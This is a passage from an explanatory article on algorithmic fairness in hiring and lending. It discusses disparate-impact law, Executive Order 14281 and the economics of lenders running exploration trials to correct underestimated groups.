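US law distinguishes between disparate treatment, treating people differently because of their group, and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group without adequate justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers both in employment. Since 1991, it has also barred employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

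The four-fifths rule comes from disparate-impact law, which President Trump targeted in 2025 with Executive Order 14281. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but it can reduce federal enforcement. In May 2026, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the order's effect on employment discrimination policy was still unclear.

If enforcement does weaken, employers will have less to fear from the federal government for ignoring a gap, but they will still risk being sued if they close it with separate cut-offs. This favours interventions that don't use group membership in individual decisions. An exploration bonus for job applicants, for example, can work even if the algorithm can't see race, ethnicity or gender. But the employer would still need group data to find out whether it was working.

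### Who pays and who benefits

Even a legal and well-designed intervention may not be worth its cost to the company that pays for it. The first loan to the applicant described earlier loses the lender $10 on average but makes a second loan worth about $40 in present value.

This assumes that the borrower comes back. If the borrower has only a 20% chance of returning to the same lender, the second loan is worth about $8 to that lender, which doesn't cover the loss on the first. The lender breaks even when the chance is about 25%. Below that, the lender refuses a loan that would have benefited the borrower and been profitable for lenders as a whole, because a rival would probably get the later business.

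A lender that runs a trial pays for the loans it grants by lottery, while regulators and competitors can also learn from the results. Customers can bear costs too, as when Meta's correction made ads more expensive. And because evidence of adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, a company that measures disparities in its own decisions may face more legal risk than one that doesn't.

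Some corrections, however, can pay for themselves. The exploring hiring algorithm was estimated to yield far more hires per interview than the recruiters did. Exploration can also be worthwhile for a lender. In the earlier example, 100 trial loans earned about $4,500 if the lender had underestimated group B, and lost about $6,500 if it hadn't. Suppose that after a successful trial, the lender could make another 1,000 such loans, worth $45,000. The trial is then worth running if the lender believes there is at least a 12% chance that it has underestimated B. If rivals noticed and took four-fifths of the new business, that threshold would rise to about 33%.

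But if B's applicants do repay less often, perhaps because earlier refusals left them poorer, the lender will have no commercial reason to continue after the trial. Narrowing the gap would then mean investing in borrowers who might later go to another lender.

A rule that applied to every lender would reduce this problem, because each would also gain some borrowers whom its rivals had helped. Alternatively, a government could cover the early losses if the lender agreed to end the programme first in a randomly chosen set of towns and publish the results there.
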